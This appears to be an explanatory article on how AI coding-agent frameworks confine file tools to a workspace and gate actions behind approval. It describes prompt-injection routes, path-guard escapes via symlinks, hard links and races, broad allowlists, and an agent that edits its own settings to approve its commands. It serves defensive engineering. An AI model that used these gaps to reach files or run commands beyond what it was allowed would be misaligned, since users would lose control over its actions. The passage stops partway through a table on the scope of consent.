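# Workspace confinement and approval gates for AI agent tools, and the gaps left when similar tools are protected differently

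## What are agent tools, and what are workspace confinement and approval for?

An AI agent combines a language model, which only produces text, with a program that lets the model act on a computer. This program, the agent framework (many developers say "harness"), provides tools, which are functions such as reading a file, changing one or running a shell command. It runs a tool when the model's output contains a call to one. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, often on their own machines and under their own accounts, so an agent can in principle reach any file its user can. Frameworks limit this in two main ways. Workspace confinement keeps the agent's file access inside a working folder, and approval holds sensitive actions until a person accepts them. But a framework usually has half a dozen or more tools that touch files, and a limit written for one does not automatically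 apply to the rest.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user wants to correct a misspelt setting in a configuration file. The framework sends the model the request and a description of each tool, including its name, purpose and arguments. The model replies with structured text that names the edit tool and gives the file path, the old wording and the new wording. The file has not changed yet. The framework parses the text, finds the matching function and decides whether to run it. If the function runs, it calls the operating system to open the file. The operating system checks whether the user's account has permission, and the write succeeds or fails. The framework then adds the outcome to the conversation as text, and the model produces either another tool call or a final answer.

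Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a framework that explicitly divides these roles, so that the model proposes an action and the host program authorises and executes it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, call the line between the model's decision and the actual event the execution boundary, and hold that enforcement is possible only there.

Checks can happen at several places along that boundary. Security engineers use the term "enforcement point" for a place in the code where the program checks a rule and can stop the action. A framework can leave a tool out of the list it sends to the model, or compare every incoming call with its permission rules before it picks a function. The function can test its own arguments, and finally the operating system can refuse the file access. For example, the Edit tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs checks inside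 the function. It refuses any path that the user has closed to reading, then requires that the text to be replaced occur in the file exactly as the model wrote it, and only once unless the model asked to replace every occurrence.

What a check covers depends on where the developer puts it. A check inside the edit function protects against bad edits, but it doesn't run when a shell command rewrites the same file. A check that receives every call could cover every tool, but only if it can work out from the arguments which files the call will touch, which isn't possible for some tools.

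### Several routes to one file

The usual tools of a coding agent differ in how they name the files they touch.

| Tool | What it does | Where the file's location appears |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Returns the contents of a file | In a path argument |
| Search | Finds files by name, or lines inside files | In a starting folder and a pattern |
| Write | Creates a file or replaces all of it | In a path argument |
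| Edit | Replaces one passage | In a path argument |
| Apply patch | Makes a set of changes, often to several files | Inside the text of the patch |
| Load image | Passes a picture to the model | In a path argument |
| Run command | Runs a shell command | Anywhere in the command, or nowhere, if the program it starts chooses its own files |
| MCP tool | Runs a function in an MCP server, a separate program that offers more tools through the Model Context Protocol | In whatever form the server's author chose |

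Products divide this list of tools differently. Snowflake's *CoCo CLI agent tools* describes a coding agent whose read tool also loads images, PDF files and notebooks. Other frameworks have a separate image tool, which is another function that opens files, so developers have to remember to add the workspace check there too.

In Claude Code, different tools can do the same job. On Windows it has two search tools, Glob for file names and Grep for file contents. Anthropic explains that both are absent by default on macOS and Linux, where the model searches by running `find` and `grep` through the shell tool, Bash. The same search of file contents is therefore checked against the user's permission rules as a Grep call on Windows but as a Bash call on macOS or Linux. If the user forbids Bash, Glob and Grep become available again. Similarly, when the model has to read a file before editing it,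 displaying the file with `cat` or `head` in the shell counts as using the Read tool.

A rule that protects a file from one tool has not always protected it from others. A Claude Code user can write a rule that denies reading a path, and would probably expect it to keep every built-in file tool away from that path. According to Anthropic, the rule has blocked the Edit tool only since version 2.1.208 and the Write tool only since version 2.1.228. In the releases between those two, Edit could not change the file but Write could.

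### What can go wrong

Agent tools can cause harm even without an attacker. A model can misread a request, pick the wrong folder or delete files that its user wanted to keep. Jin and colleagues list "over-privileged action" first in their table of threats, giving the example of an agent that modifies files outside its assigned task. They separately list commands that irreversibly delete, overwrite, send or publish something.

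The deliberate version is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a file, web page or tool result as instructions. It works because the user's request and the material the agent reads both reach the model as text, and the model can't reliably tell which text it should obey. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes this as the primary threat to coding agents. It lists sources of injected text such as malicious repositories and pull requests, a project's recorded history, the instruction files that agents read in a project folder, and responses from a malicious MCP server.

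A downloaded repository can also contain code that runs without any decision by the model. It may define hooks, which are shell commands triggered by events such as submitting a prompt, or list MCP servers and the commands that start them. Skills, which are packages of instructions for a particular kind of task, can include scripts. NVIDIA points out that hooks and MCP start-up commands often run outside the agent's sandbox, and that one poisoned hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it. In an interactive session, Claude Code prompts the user to confirm that they trust a new folder. It also has a separate approval prompt for MCP servers that the project defines. Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory but does not audit the security of any MCP server, so the person who installs a server must judge its code.

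### Confinement, approval and the sandbox

Workspace confinement is any control that keeps an agent's file access inside the workspace. It is commonly done with a path guard, which is code that works out where a path really leads and then accepts or rejects it before a file operation. Confinement limits the damage from a confused model to one project. It also keeps an injected instruction away from credentials and from start-up files in the user's home folder, some of which run automatically. NVIDIA classes blocking writes outside the workspace as mandatory and blocking reads outside it as recommended. It also wants the agent's own configuration files protected from the agent wherever they are, since a boundary around the project folder doesn't protect a hook definition inside it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, used "confinement"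 in a stronger sense, for letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that the program cannot release the data. A path guard doesn't ensure this, because the agent may still send what it reads in the workspace elsewhere unless something else controls the network.

An approval gate holds a tool call until a person, or a reviewer acting for them, accepts it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before edits and most commands, and the user can accept an action once or from then on. In auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code, a separate classifier model reviews the calls instead. Gates exist for questions that a path rule cannot settle, such as whether the user wants a particular branch deleted. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of rule a "prescript", meaning a rule that someone must follow before access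 is allowed, which makes room for human judgement. NVIDIA warns that people who are prompted repeatedly start approving risky actions without reading them.

An operating-system sandbox is a set of limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces on a process and on every process it starts. Agents need one because of the shell tool. A framework can inspect the text of a command before it runs, but NVIDIA observes that once a separate program has started, the framework can't monitor or control what that program does. The operating system can, because every file access passes through it. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the working-directory boundary in Manual mode is a permission prompt on the file tools, so a Bash command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can; to restrict commands at the operating-system level, the user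 has to turn on sandboxing. However, a sandbox doesn't check the purpose of an edit, so it permits one inside the workspace even if it ruins the project.

### Three older ideas

The problem of making a check cover every route to a resource is more than fifty years old in computer security, and the early texts describe it more precisely than most current product pages do.

Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Earlier defences tried to keep outsiders off the machine, but his panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs. The panel proposed the reference monitor, a design in which the system checks every reference by a program to any other program, data or device against a list of the references allowed to that user.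 The list can be pictured as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to be completely analysed and tested.

Anderson's comment on the second requirement matters most for agent tools. He said that if a system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. He applied this to a Honeywell machine of the time, whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. For input and output, though, the program called the operating system's supervisor, which acted for the user with that memory check mostly suspended. The supervisor could hardly count as part of the security mechanism, because it and its supporting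 software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely. An agent framework's shell tool is in much the same position when a path guard confines the file tools but the shell can do the same work without one.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder made the requirement a design principle, which they called complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant it to cover the whole system, including start-up, recovery and maintenance. Two of their other remarks explain why breaches of the principle last so long. Mistakes that open an unwanted path go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users don't try improper paths. And a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing it, which people soon notice, while a faulty mechanism that forbids access tends to fail by allowing it. They therefore preferred to refuse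 access by default and list what is allowed.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Hardy calls the account "a nearly true story". Staff had given Tymshare's compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save statistics on how customers used the programming language. That directory also held the company's billing records. The compiler let each user name a file for debugging output, and one user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it there. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

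Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user who ran it and Tymshare, with no way to state which it was using for a given write. He finds the obvious repairs, such as having the compiler check for forbidden names, either incomplete or harmful to legitimate use. His own remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it, so that a program cannot use one party's authority to carry out the other's request. An agent framework is the same kind of deputy. It holds the authority of the user's account, but the file name in a tool call comes from a model that may have taken it from text someone else wrote. Jin and colleagues accordingly include the confused deputy in their list of threats.

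A less often repeated lesson in Hardy is that a new permission can make correct code wrong. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone other than its author gave the compiler a new permission. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Adding a tool to an agent framework, or a folder to its workspace, calls for the same tedious review.

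### Why an instruction in the prompt does not enforce anything

A simpler method is to tell the model which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) measured how well that works. The study used 507 tools for business services such as payments, messaging and identity management, and 200 tasks designed to lead an agent with one role to pick a tool that belongs to another. Some tasks included an outright request for the forbidden operation, while others only implied it, included a claim of special rank ("I'm the CFO") or led up to it from a harmless first step. Each model saw between 71 and 182 tools at once and had to pick one. The figures below give the share of tasks in which it picked a tool outside its role.

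| Model | All tools visible, no instruction | All tools visible, permitted tools listed in the prompt | Other tools removed from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In this table, the range of 48.5 to 68.5% is for models that received no instruction. Uppala wrongly attributes it in the abstract to models "explicitly instructed not to", and Lee and Lee repeat it as the rate under prompt-only control. The fair comparison for a prompt is 4.0 to 37.0%, against zero.

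Those numbers come from only three models, all small, and one wording of the instruction. Uppala also forced the models to call a tool, so they could not decline. In a separate run where they could, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call on 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not fulfil, with only the prompt to restrain it. The forced choice may therefore account for much of its 11.5%. The instruction had no visible benefit for Qwen, though, on tasks that only implied the forbidden action. Qwen went wrong on 58% of them with the list and 52% without it.

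A stronger model with a better prompt might well get close to zero. The prompt still would not enforce the rule, because no code checks the model's calls against the prompt before running them. The instruction also reaches the model through the same channel as any injected text that contradicts it.

The zero in the last column is different because it follows from the design. A model cannot choose a tool that isn't on its list, and Uppala adds a second check when the call arrives, in case the model names a tool it never saw. The guarantee assumes a trustworthy tool registry and sound proof of the agent's identity. It also covers only which tools the agent can use. A coding agent can rarely do without its read, edit and shell tools, so the limits must apply to the files those tools touch.

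A test by Lee and Lee shows the difference in software that companies use to share data under contract. Protected data leaked in 54 of 219 adversarial trials when tools were hidden from the model, and in 56 of 219 when the model was only given instructions. Such a small improvement is to be expected when protected values can appear in the results of tools the agent is allowed to use. When code at the tool boundary withheld the protected fields, they reached the model in none of 105 cases, compared with all 105 when only the prompt stated the duty to protect them. The code covered only the named fields, however, and sensitive values outside them got through in all seven cases.

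## How does a framework check that a path lies inside the workspace?

The path guard that confines the file tools receives a path from the model as text. The file or folder that the path refers to depends on the current folder, the operating system and any symbolic links (file-system entries that point to other paths) along the way. Several published defects come from guards that skipped the last step of resolving the path.

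### The steps in order

Suppose Ana's workspace is `/home/ana/app`, and the model calls the read tool with the path `src/../config.json`. A complete guard does the following.

1. It joins the path to the workspace root, which gives `/home/ana/app/src/../config.json`. An absolute path, one that begins with a slash, skips this step.
2. It normalises the result by removing `.` and `..` steps and doubled slashes from the text. This gives `/home/ana/app/config.json`.
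3. It resolves symbolic links by asking the operating system where each part of the path leads, usually through a function called `realpath`. If `config.json` is a link to `settings/dev.json`, the answer is `/home/ana/app/settings/dev.json`. This is the canonical path.
4. It compares the canonical path with the root one component at a time. The file is inside if the first three components are `home`, `ana` and `app`.
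5. It reads the file it has just checked, rather than starting again from the model's original text.

Errors can arise as early as the joining step, because frameworks add their own path conventions. For example, Docker's *Filesystem Tool* documents that the file tools in Docker's agent framework expand a leading `~` to the user's home folder. If the guard and the tool apply different conventions, the tool opens a different path from the one the guard checked. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that runs on Node.js, had a defect of this kind. GitLab's *GHSA-27cr-4p5m-74rj* (2026) reports that a mismatch in how some tools handled absolute paths prefixed with `@` let those paths past the workspace check. OpenClaw has since patched the defect.

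The guard has to resolve links in the workspace root as well as in the target path. On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a guard that resolved only the target would reject every file in a workspace under `/tmp`.

Normalising and resolving a path can also give different answers. If `src` is a link to a folder elsewhere, Unix follows the link before going up a level, so the model's original path leads to a `config.json` beside that other folder, while the normalised path leads to the one in the workspace. Neil (2025) adds in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, an article on the Go programming language's blog, that Windows treats `a/../b` as `b` even if `a` does not exist. A guard can use either interpretation as long as it opens the same file it checked.

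### Five paths and three checks

Suppose Ana's workspace contains `assets`, a link to `/home/ana/shared`, where she keeps pictures for several projects. An older copy of the project is in `/home/ana/app-old`. The table shows the results of three kinds of check on five paths. The string-prefix check joins the path to the root and tests whether the resulting text begins with `/home/ana/app`. The normalised check removes the `..` steps and compares components, but does not read the disk. The canonical check performs every step.

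| Path in the tool call | Where it leads | String-prefix check | Normalised check | Canonical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `src/main.py` | `/home/ana/app/src/main.py` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `../notes/todo.txt` | `/home/ana/notes/todo.txt` | Accepts, wrongly | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/home/ana/app-old/config.json` | The same path | Accepts, wrongly | Refuses | Refuses |
| `assets/logo.png` | `/home/ana/shared/logo.png` | Accepts, wrongly | Accepts, wrongly | Refuses |
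| `assets/new.txt`, which does not exist yet | `/home/ana/shared/new.txt` | Accepts, wrongly | Accepts, wrongly | Refuses, if it resolves the parent folder |

The string-prefix check accepts all five paths because, once joined, they begin with the same 13 characters. Normalising the paths before testing the prefix would correct the result for the `..` row but not for the next row, because `app-old` begins with `app`.

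Two well-known programs had the sibling-folder defect in 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes it in the Model Context Protocol project's file server, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) describes it in Claude Code, which matched prefixes instead of comparing canonical paths. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported both. GitLab's database scores them 9.6 and 9.1 out of 10, respectively. The Claude Code score seems high, because that defect did harm only if a folder with a matching name existed or someone could create one, and if untrusted text also reached the model. Version 2025.7.1 of the server and version 0.2.111 of Claude Code fix the defect. Comparing whole path components avoids the mistake, and so does adding a slash to the end of the root before comparing.

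Neil considers the normalised check sufficient when nobody hostile can access the local file system. Pydantic's *FileSystem*, which documents the file tools of the Pydantic AI Harness framework, describes a similar case. The framework checks only the text of the path on some storage services because they can't resolve links, and this check is exact where the storage has no links. A coding agent's workspace rarely meets these conditions, because a downloaded Git repository can contain symbolic links and the agent's own shell commands can create more.

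A canonical check refuses even a logo that Ana linked into the project on purpose. The safe fix is to add `/home/ana/shared` as a second allowed folder. Exempting links from the check would also allow every link she didn't create.

Search tools need to check each file they find as well as the starting folder, because a folder inside the workspace can contain links to files outside it. Pydantic's file tools therefore apply the same containment check to each path the search program prints before showing it to the model, and they don't follow folder links that lead outside the workspace. They also match their deny patterns against a link's target, so a link to `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, gets the same protection as `.env` itself.

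Other platforms complicate the comparison. On a file system that ignores case, `.GIT/config` and `.git/config` are the same file, so Pydantic's deny patterns ignore case too. Neil notes that on Windows the path `\foo` does not count as absolute, because it is relative to the current drive. Windows paths can also point to another computer on the network. OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* says that the framework rejects a path to a foreign network share before looking it up, even if an alias would lead back into the workspace.

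### Files that do not exist yet

Write tools often create files, and `realpath` normally fails when its target is missing. A guard might then use the normalised path instead, on the assumption that a missing file cannot be a link. It would accept `assets/new.txt`, and the tool would create the file in `/home/ana/shared`.

A better method is to walk up the path to the first folder that exists, resolve that folder, and add the missing names back on. For `assets/new.txt`, the first existing folder is `assets`, which resolves to `/home/ana/shared`, so the guard refuses. Helix Agents' *Workspaces Security*, the security documentation of another agent framework for Node.js, describes this walk and says it works even when several levels of folders are missing.

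The walk alone does not handle a dangling link, a link whose target does not exist. A function that follows links reports the path as missing, so the guard checks the parent folder instead, which is an ordinary folder in the workspace. But the link itself exists, and a write through it creates the missing target wherever the link points, even outside the workspace.

OpenClaw had this defect until version 2026.2.26. OSV's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes a link inside the workspace that pointed to a non-existent file outside it. The first write through the link could pass the guard and create that file. The entry mentions only the first write, presumably because the file then exists and an ordinary canonical check finds that it is outside. The fix works out where the missing target would be and checks whether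 that location is inside the root. Links to missing files inside the workspace still work. GitLab's *GHSA-mgrq-9f93-wpp5* (2026) dates the advisory to 12 March and scores it 7.6.

OpenClaw fixed a closely related defect in the same release. OSV's *GHSA-qcc4-p59m-p54m* (2026) describes how dangling links could let workspace-only writes, including those of the patch tool, land outside the workspace despite the sandbox's boundary checks. The new code resolves each link through the folders that exist and refuses the write if the result is outside the boundary.

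Docker's file tools reject every dangling link, including one in a parent folder, once a user has configured any folder restriction. This blocks some harmless writes, such as creating a file through a link whose target would have been in the workspace. But it avoids the need to work out where a missing file would be created, which the two OpenClaw advisories suggest is easy to get wrong.

### Hard links and mounted folders

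A hard link is a second name for the same file. Both names lead directly to the same data and neither is the original, so `realpath` has no path to follow. If a file in Ana's home folder also has a name inside `/home/ana/app`, `realpath` correctly returns the name inside that folder, and every comparison succeeds even though the file also has a name outside it.

GitLab's *GHSA-3jx4-q2m7-r496* (2026), an advisory of 4 March, reports that OpenClaw followed such names in versions before 2026.2.25. PT Security's *PT-2026-25512 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) adds that the agent could therefore read and change files outside the workspace. The defect mattered mainly to people who had turned on OpenClaw's workspace restriction, `tools.fs.workspaceOnly`, because without it there was no workspace limit to get around. The setting is off by default.

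The fix rejects a target file that has more than one name. According to PT Security, it applies to the path checks for reading, writing and editing, the separate checks in the patch tool, and the checks on folders that OpenClaw makes available to its sandbox. OpenClaw added tests for all three.

A guard can detect hard links because the file system stores a count of each file's names. The guard can't tell from the count where the other names are, so relying on it means refusing some harmless files too. For example, the JavaScript package manager pnpm often installs packages as hard links to a central store. OpenClaw publishes its guard as a separate library, fs-safe, and describes hard-link rejection there as an extra layer of defence, not as authorisation, because it depends on what the platform reports.

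The practical danger is also narrower than GitLab's score of 8.1 suggests. Git does not record hard links, so an ordinary clone cannot bring one in. A program already running on the machine has to create the link, and such a program can often open the outside file directly. The check is most useful when the file tools can open files that the program that made the link cannot.

Mounted folders are even harder to tell from ordinary ones. A mount attaches a disk or folder at some point in the directory tree, and a bind mount makes an existing folder appear in a second place. If an administrator mounts `/srv/data` at `/home/ana/app/data`, files there have canonical paths inside the workspace. Go's `os.Root`, a feature for confining file access to one folder, allows access to them. Neil explains that `os.Root` is meant to guard against things an ordinary user can create, such as symbolic links,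 whereas a bind mount needs administrator rights.

That is a sensible limit for an agent running under an ordinary account. But it means that anyone who mounts a folder inside the workspace gives the agent access to that folder, probably without thinking of it as granting permission.

### When the file system changes between check and use

Even if a guard checks a path correctly, the tool may open the wrong file, because another program can replace a folder on the path with a link after the check. The operating system follows the path again when it opens the file, and the link takes it somewhere else. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Neil describes a variant in which a program moves a folder while the operating system is still working through the path.

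An agent's workspace can change between the path check and the write, because a build may be running in the background or a second agent may be working in the same folder. Approval makes this interval much longer, since a person may take several minutes to read a proposed change. Pydantic therefore resolves and checks the path again after the person answers. It also rereads the file, and the write fails if the contents differ from what the person saw. This shortens the interval to what it would be without approval, but doesn't eliminate it.

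The first defence against the race is to open files more strictly. On Unix systems, the `O_NOFOLLOW` option makes opening fail if the last component of the path is a symbolic link. Helix Agents uses it for reading and writing after the canonical check, when a link in that position can only mean that the path has changed since the check. The option does not cover folders higher up the path, and Helix Agents acknowledges that a race there remains possible. Pydantic also states that its checks don't catch a link that changes between check and use. Both projects recommend running the agent inside a sandbox if that risk matters.

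A stronger method is to open the file first and then check what was opened. An open file has a handle, a reference that stays with the same file even if every name on the path changes. OpenClaw adopted this method for file reads in OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it supports. OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) describes an earlier race there that could return data from outside the permitted folder. From version 2026.4.22, the code opens the file without following a link at the end of the path, checks the handle against the permitted folder, and rejects unsafe links before returning any data. On platforms that cannot report a path for an open handle, the code falls back on a strict walk through the parent folders.

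OpenClaw's library applies a similar principle more widely. According to its documentation, functions that report whether a file exists or list a folder do check the boundary, but their results can't be relied on for a later operation. Code that checks whether a file is safe and then opens it by name recreates the race.

### Opening files relative to a folder handle

The guard can also hold a handle to the workspace folder and have the operating system open every path from there, so that the check and the opening are one operation. The older Unix call for this, `openat`, is not enough by itself. Go's design proposal for `os.Root` notes that it still accepts absolute paths, `..` steps out of the folder, and links that lead outside.

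Linux added a stricter call, `openat2`, in version 5.6. The Linux man-pages project's *openat2(2)* (2026) says the call's main purpose is to let trusted programs restrict how the system resolves untrusted paths. The program passes a folder handle, a path and a set of flags. With the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call fails if any step of the path leads outside the folder.

For Ana's workspace, the framework would open `/home/ana/app` once and keep the handle. When the model requests `assets/logo.png`, the kernel reaches `assets`, finds a link to an absolute path and returns an error. It also refuses `../notes/todo.txt`. If another program is moving folders and the kernel cannot verify that a `..` step stayed inside the workspace, it returns a different error, and the framework can retry.

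`RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects all absolute links, even those that point back into the workspace. A related flag, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, treats the workspace as the top of the file system. The link to `/home/ana/shared` would then lead to `/home/ana/app/home/ana/shared`, which doesn't exist, so Ana's logo would be missing.

Neither flag helps with hard links, since the name really is inside the folder. To detect them, a guard still has to check the opened file's link count. A separate flag, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, blocks paths that cross into any mounted folder. *openat2(2)* advises programs to make this flag configurable unless they use it for a specific security purpose, because bind mounts are common and blocking them can break a working system. Another flag blocks the special links under `/proc`, where Linux presents information about running programs. Inside a container, these links can refer to objects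 outside the container.

Few frameworks can simply switch to `openat2`. Many run on Node.js, which does not offer the call, and Helix Agents gives this as the reason for its remaining race. OpenClaw uses a small helper program, compiled separately for each platform, that calls `openat2` on Linux and uses comparable methods on macOS and Windows. By default, many operations fall back on ordinary JavaScript checks when the helper is missing. Users who need the stronger guarantee can set `OPENCLAW_FS_SAFE_NATIVE_MODE` to `require`, which makes those operations fail instead.

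Docker's agent combines a path check with folder handles, but only if the user configures it. By default, its file tools are unrestricted, so an absolute path or a `..` step can reach anything the agent's process can. To confine the tools, the user lists permitted folders in `allow_list` and forbidden folders in `deny_list`, which takes precedence if the two conflict. Docker's example allows the working directory and the home folder but denies `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`, where many people keep login keys.

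The tools resolve links before comparing a path with these lists. They also open each allowed folder as an `os.Root`, so an escape that gets past the first check should still fail when the tool opens the file. A refused call returns an error to the model, which can then try something else.

Docker describes this second check only for the allow list, so a denied folder inside an allowed one, such as `~/.ssh` in the example, seems to depend on the first check alone. If the agent doesn't need the home folder, it is better to leave `~` off the allow list than to allow it and deny the sensitive parts.

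Docker says the kernel performs the second check. Neil wrote in March 2025 that in the first version of `os.Root`, Go's own library did much of the checking through the `openat` family of calls, with `openat2` planned for later. This matters because library code can contain the same kinds of mistakes as a guard in a framework. In July, Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) said that `os.Root` on Unix did not stop a final link from leading outside when the path ended in a slash. Go fixed this in versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5.

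Two earlier reports concern smaller leaks. OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) describes a race on Linux that could make the function for changing file permissions act on a file outside the folder. OSV's *GO-2026-4602* (2026) describes directory listings that could reveal information about outside files, such as their size, but not their contents. In total, three defects were reported in five months in code whose purpose is containment. A shared library is still better than a separate guard in every framework, because one repair can serve all of them. However, Go compiles its library into each program, so Docker's users get the repair only when Docker builds its agent with a corrected version.

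### Access that never reaches the guard

All of these designs check paths that a tool passes to the guard, but a shell command doesn't pass any. Pydantic says that shell commands ignore its root folder. Helix Agents says the same of its `local-bash` workspace, where any program the agent starts runs as the host user and can read whatever that user can read.

A guard could find and resolve the path in `cat ../notes/todo.txt`, but `npm test` contains no path, and the files it uses depend on the project's test scripts. Helix Agents instead runs only commands that the operator has listed, and it rejects symbols that chain commands together or expand into lists of files. These rules don't restrict which files an allowed program opens.

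File tools can start programs too. Docker's agent has a setting, `post_edit`, that runs a command after each edit to a matching file, for example to tidy the formatting. The allow list applies to the edit but not to the command, because the formatter is a separate program that opens files itself. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is also a separate program, so each one needs its own path guard. The 2025 defect in the MCP project's file server was in such a guard.

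The projects acknowledge that their guards offer limited protection. Pydantic calls its checks "a guardrail, not isolation", and OpenClaw says its library is not a sandbox. Helix Agents assumes that anyone handling untrusted input will run the whole framework inside a container or virtual machine.

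## How does an approval gate decide when to ask, and what does a yes authorise?

The approval gate handles what a path guard can't check, such as whether Ana wants her branch published. It runs, refuses or holds each tool call according to rules that Ana, her employer or the framework's developers wrote in advance.

### Deny, ask and allow rules

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a general order in which a gate checks its rules. The gate checks the deny rules first and blocks any action that matches one. It then checks the allow rules, lets matching actions run, and asks a person about the rest. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also let users mark commands that always need a person's approval. The gate has to check these ask rules before the allow rules, because otherwise a broad allow rule would let the marked commands run without approval.

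Suppose Ana writes three rules. The file tools may not touch `.env`, where she keeps passwords. Commands that begin with `git push` need her approval. All commands that begin with `git` may run. The gate asks about anything the rules don't cover.

| Tool call | Rules that match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit `.env` | Deny | The gate refuses, and the model receives an error |
| Run `git log` | Allow | The command runs |
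| Run `git push origin main` | Ask and allow | Ana sees a prompt |
| Run `npm test` | None | Ana sees a prompt |

If the gate checked allow rules before ask rules, it would publish her branch without a prompt. The result for `npm test` depends only on the default. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before running a command that no rule matches, which Anthropic calls fail-closed matching.

Frameworks also have built-in lists of commands that run without approval, so that users don't have to approve every harmless one. Claude Code runs `ls`, `cat` and `git status` without asking because they only read. But a read-only command can still expose a protected file. Ana's deny rule names only the file tools, so if a framework applied it only to those tools and had `cat` on its built-in list, the shell could still display `.env`.

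A permission mode determines how calls are handled when no rule decides them. Claude Code's Accept Edits mode allows file edits in the working directory and a fixed set of shell commands without asking. The name is a little misleading, since those commands include `rm`, which deletes files. Auto mode leaves most of the riskier calls to its classifier, and a bypass mode skips the prompts altogether.

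Codex prompts the user for approval mainly when a command needs something outside its sandbox. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the sandbox sets the technical limits and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask to exceed them. Rules can exempt particular commands. OpenAI's own rules let `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which only display pull requests on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Administrators can also impose requirements that individual users can't override.

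All these rules sit in settings files, and an agent that can edit its own settings can approve its own commands. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a formal study of prompt injection, models this problem in the code editor VS Code. Revoking a command's approval did not help in the model, because the agent could restore it. Since version 1.104, VS Code's agent asks the user before it edits the workspace's settings files, and terminal commands are approved automatically only if the user turns this on in the chat view.

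### Why command allowlists are hard

An allowlist is a list of commands that may run without a prompt. The gate compares the text of a command with the list before the shell interprets it. The shell then expands variables and wildcards, splits the line at operators such as `&&`, and looks up each program's name in a series of folders, so a match on the first word doesn't establish what will run. Claude Code's Manual mode therefore prompts the user before running any command it can't fully analyse, even if a rule such as `Bash(git *)` allows part of it.

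Anthropic notes that deny rules match the command as written. A rule against `curl` stops `curl`, but not a Python script that fetches the same page, so a user who wants to block network access needs a sandbox.

Even perfect parsing of a command's text wouldn't show what the program does next. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026), a working draft, gives an example with no attacker and no misbehaving model. A developer approves `git commit -m "wip"` in a project with a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before each commit. This hook adds every changed file to the commit. The agent later runs exactly the approved command, and the commit includes a scratch file that the developer never meant to add. In Claude Code this happened in 9 of 20 runs. Wang planted the hook, so the figure doesn't measure how often such surprises occur in ordinary projects.

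Rules for interpreters are worse, because allowing every command that begins with `python` allows any program written in Python. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43% had interpreter rules that in practice allow nearly as much. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those with allow rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone with an allow rule for shell commands had a broad one.

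*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users allowed all commands beginning with `python`. One configuration file gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the protections off.

Shorter lists cause a different problem, which is that they lead to more prompts for normal use. Weng (2026) measured this with a prototype gate in *What You Approve Is What Executes*. The prototype looks for dangerous effects in a command, such as sending data away or deleting files, and flags most programs that are not on its trusted list. Weng ran it on 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It let 10.0% run without a prompt, all of which used trusted programs. Weng also tested 28,798 examples of normal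 use from tldr-pages, a community collection of command examples. The prototype would have prompted for 95.9% of these, and it marked 87.0% as impossible to inspect, mostly because the program wasn't on the list. A longer list would mean fewer prompts but more undetected misuse.

Both figures probably make the gate look worse than it would be in practice. Of the 133 catalogue commands that got through, 85 only wrote to scratch folders such as `/tmp`. The examples of normal use come from 6,503 different tools, whereas most developers routinely use the same few dozen and could add those to the list. But the most common programs are also the most powerful, so tuning the list won't remove the trade-off.

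### How far a yes reaches

A person who answers a prompt can often choose how long the answer lasts. Codex offers approval for one action, or for that type of action during the session. Claude Code's Manual mode offers approval once or from then on. Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) that prompts for MCP tools should offer permissions of intermediate scope, because the usual choice is between once and always.

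| Scope of consent | What the yes covers | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The call in the prompt | Files, links and hooks the call depends on, until it runs |
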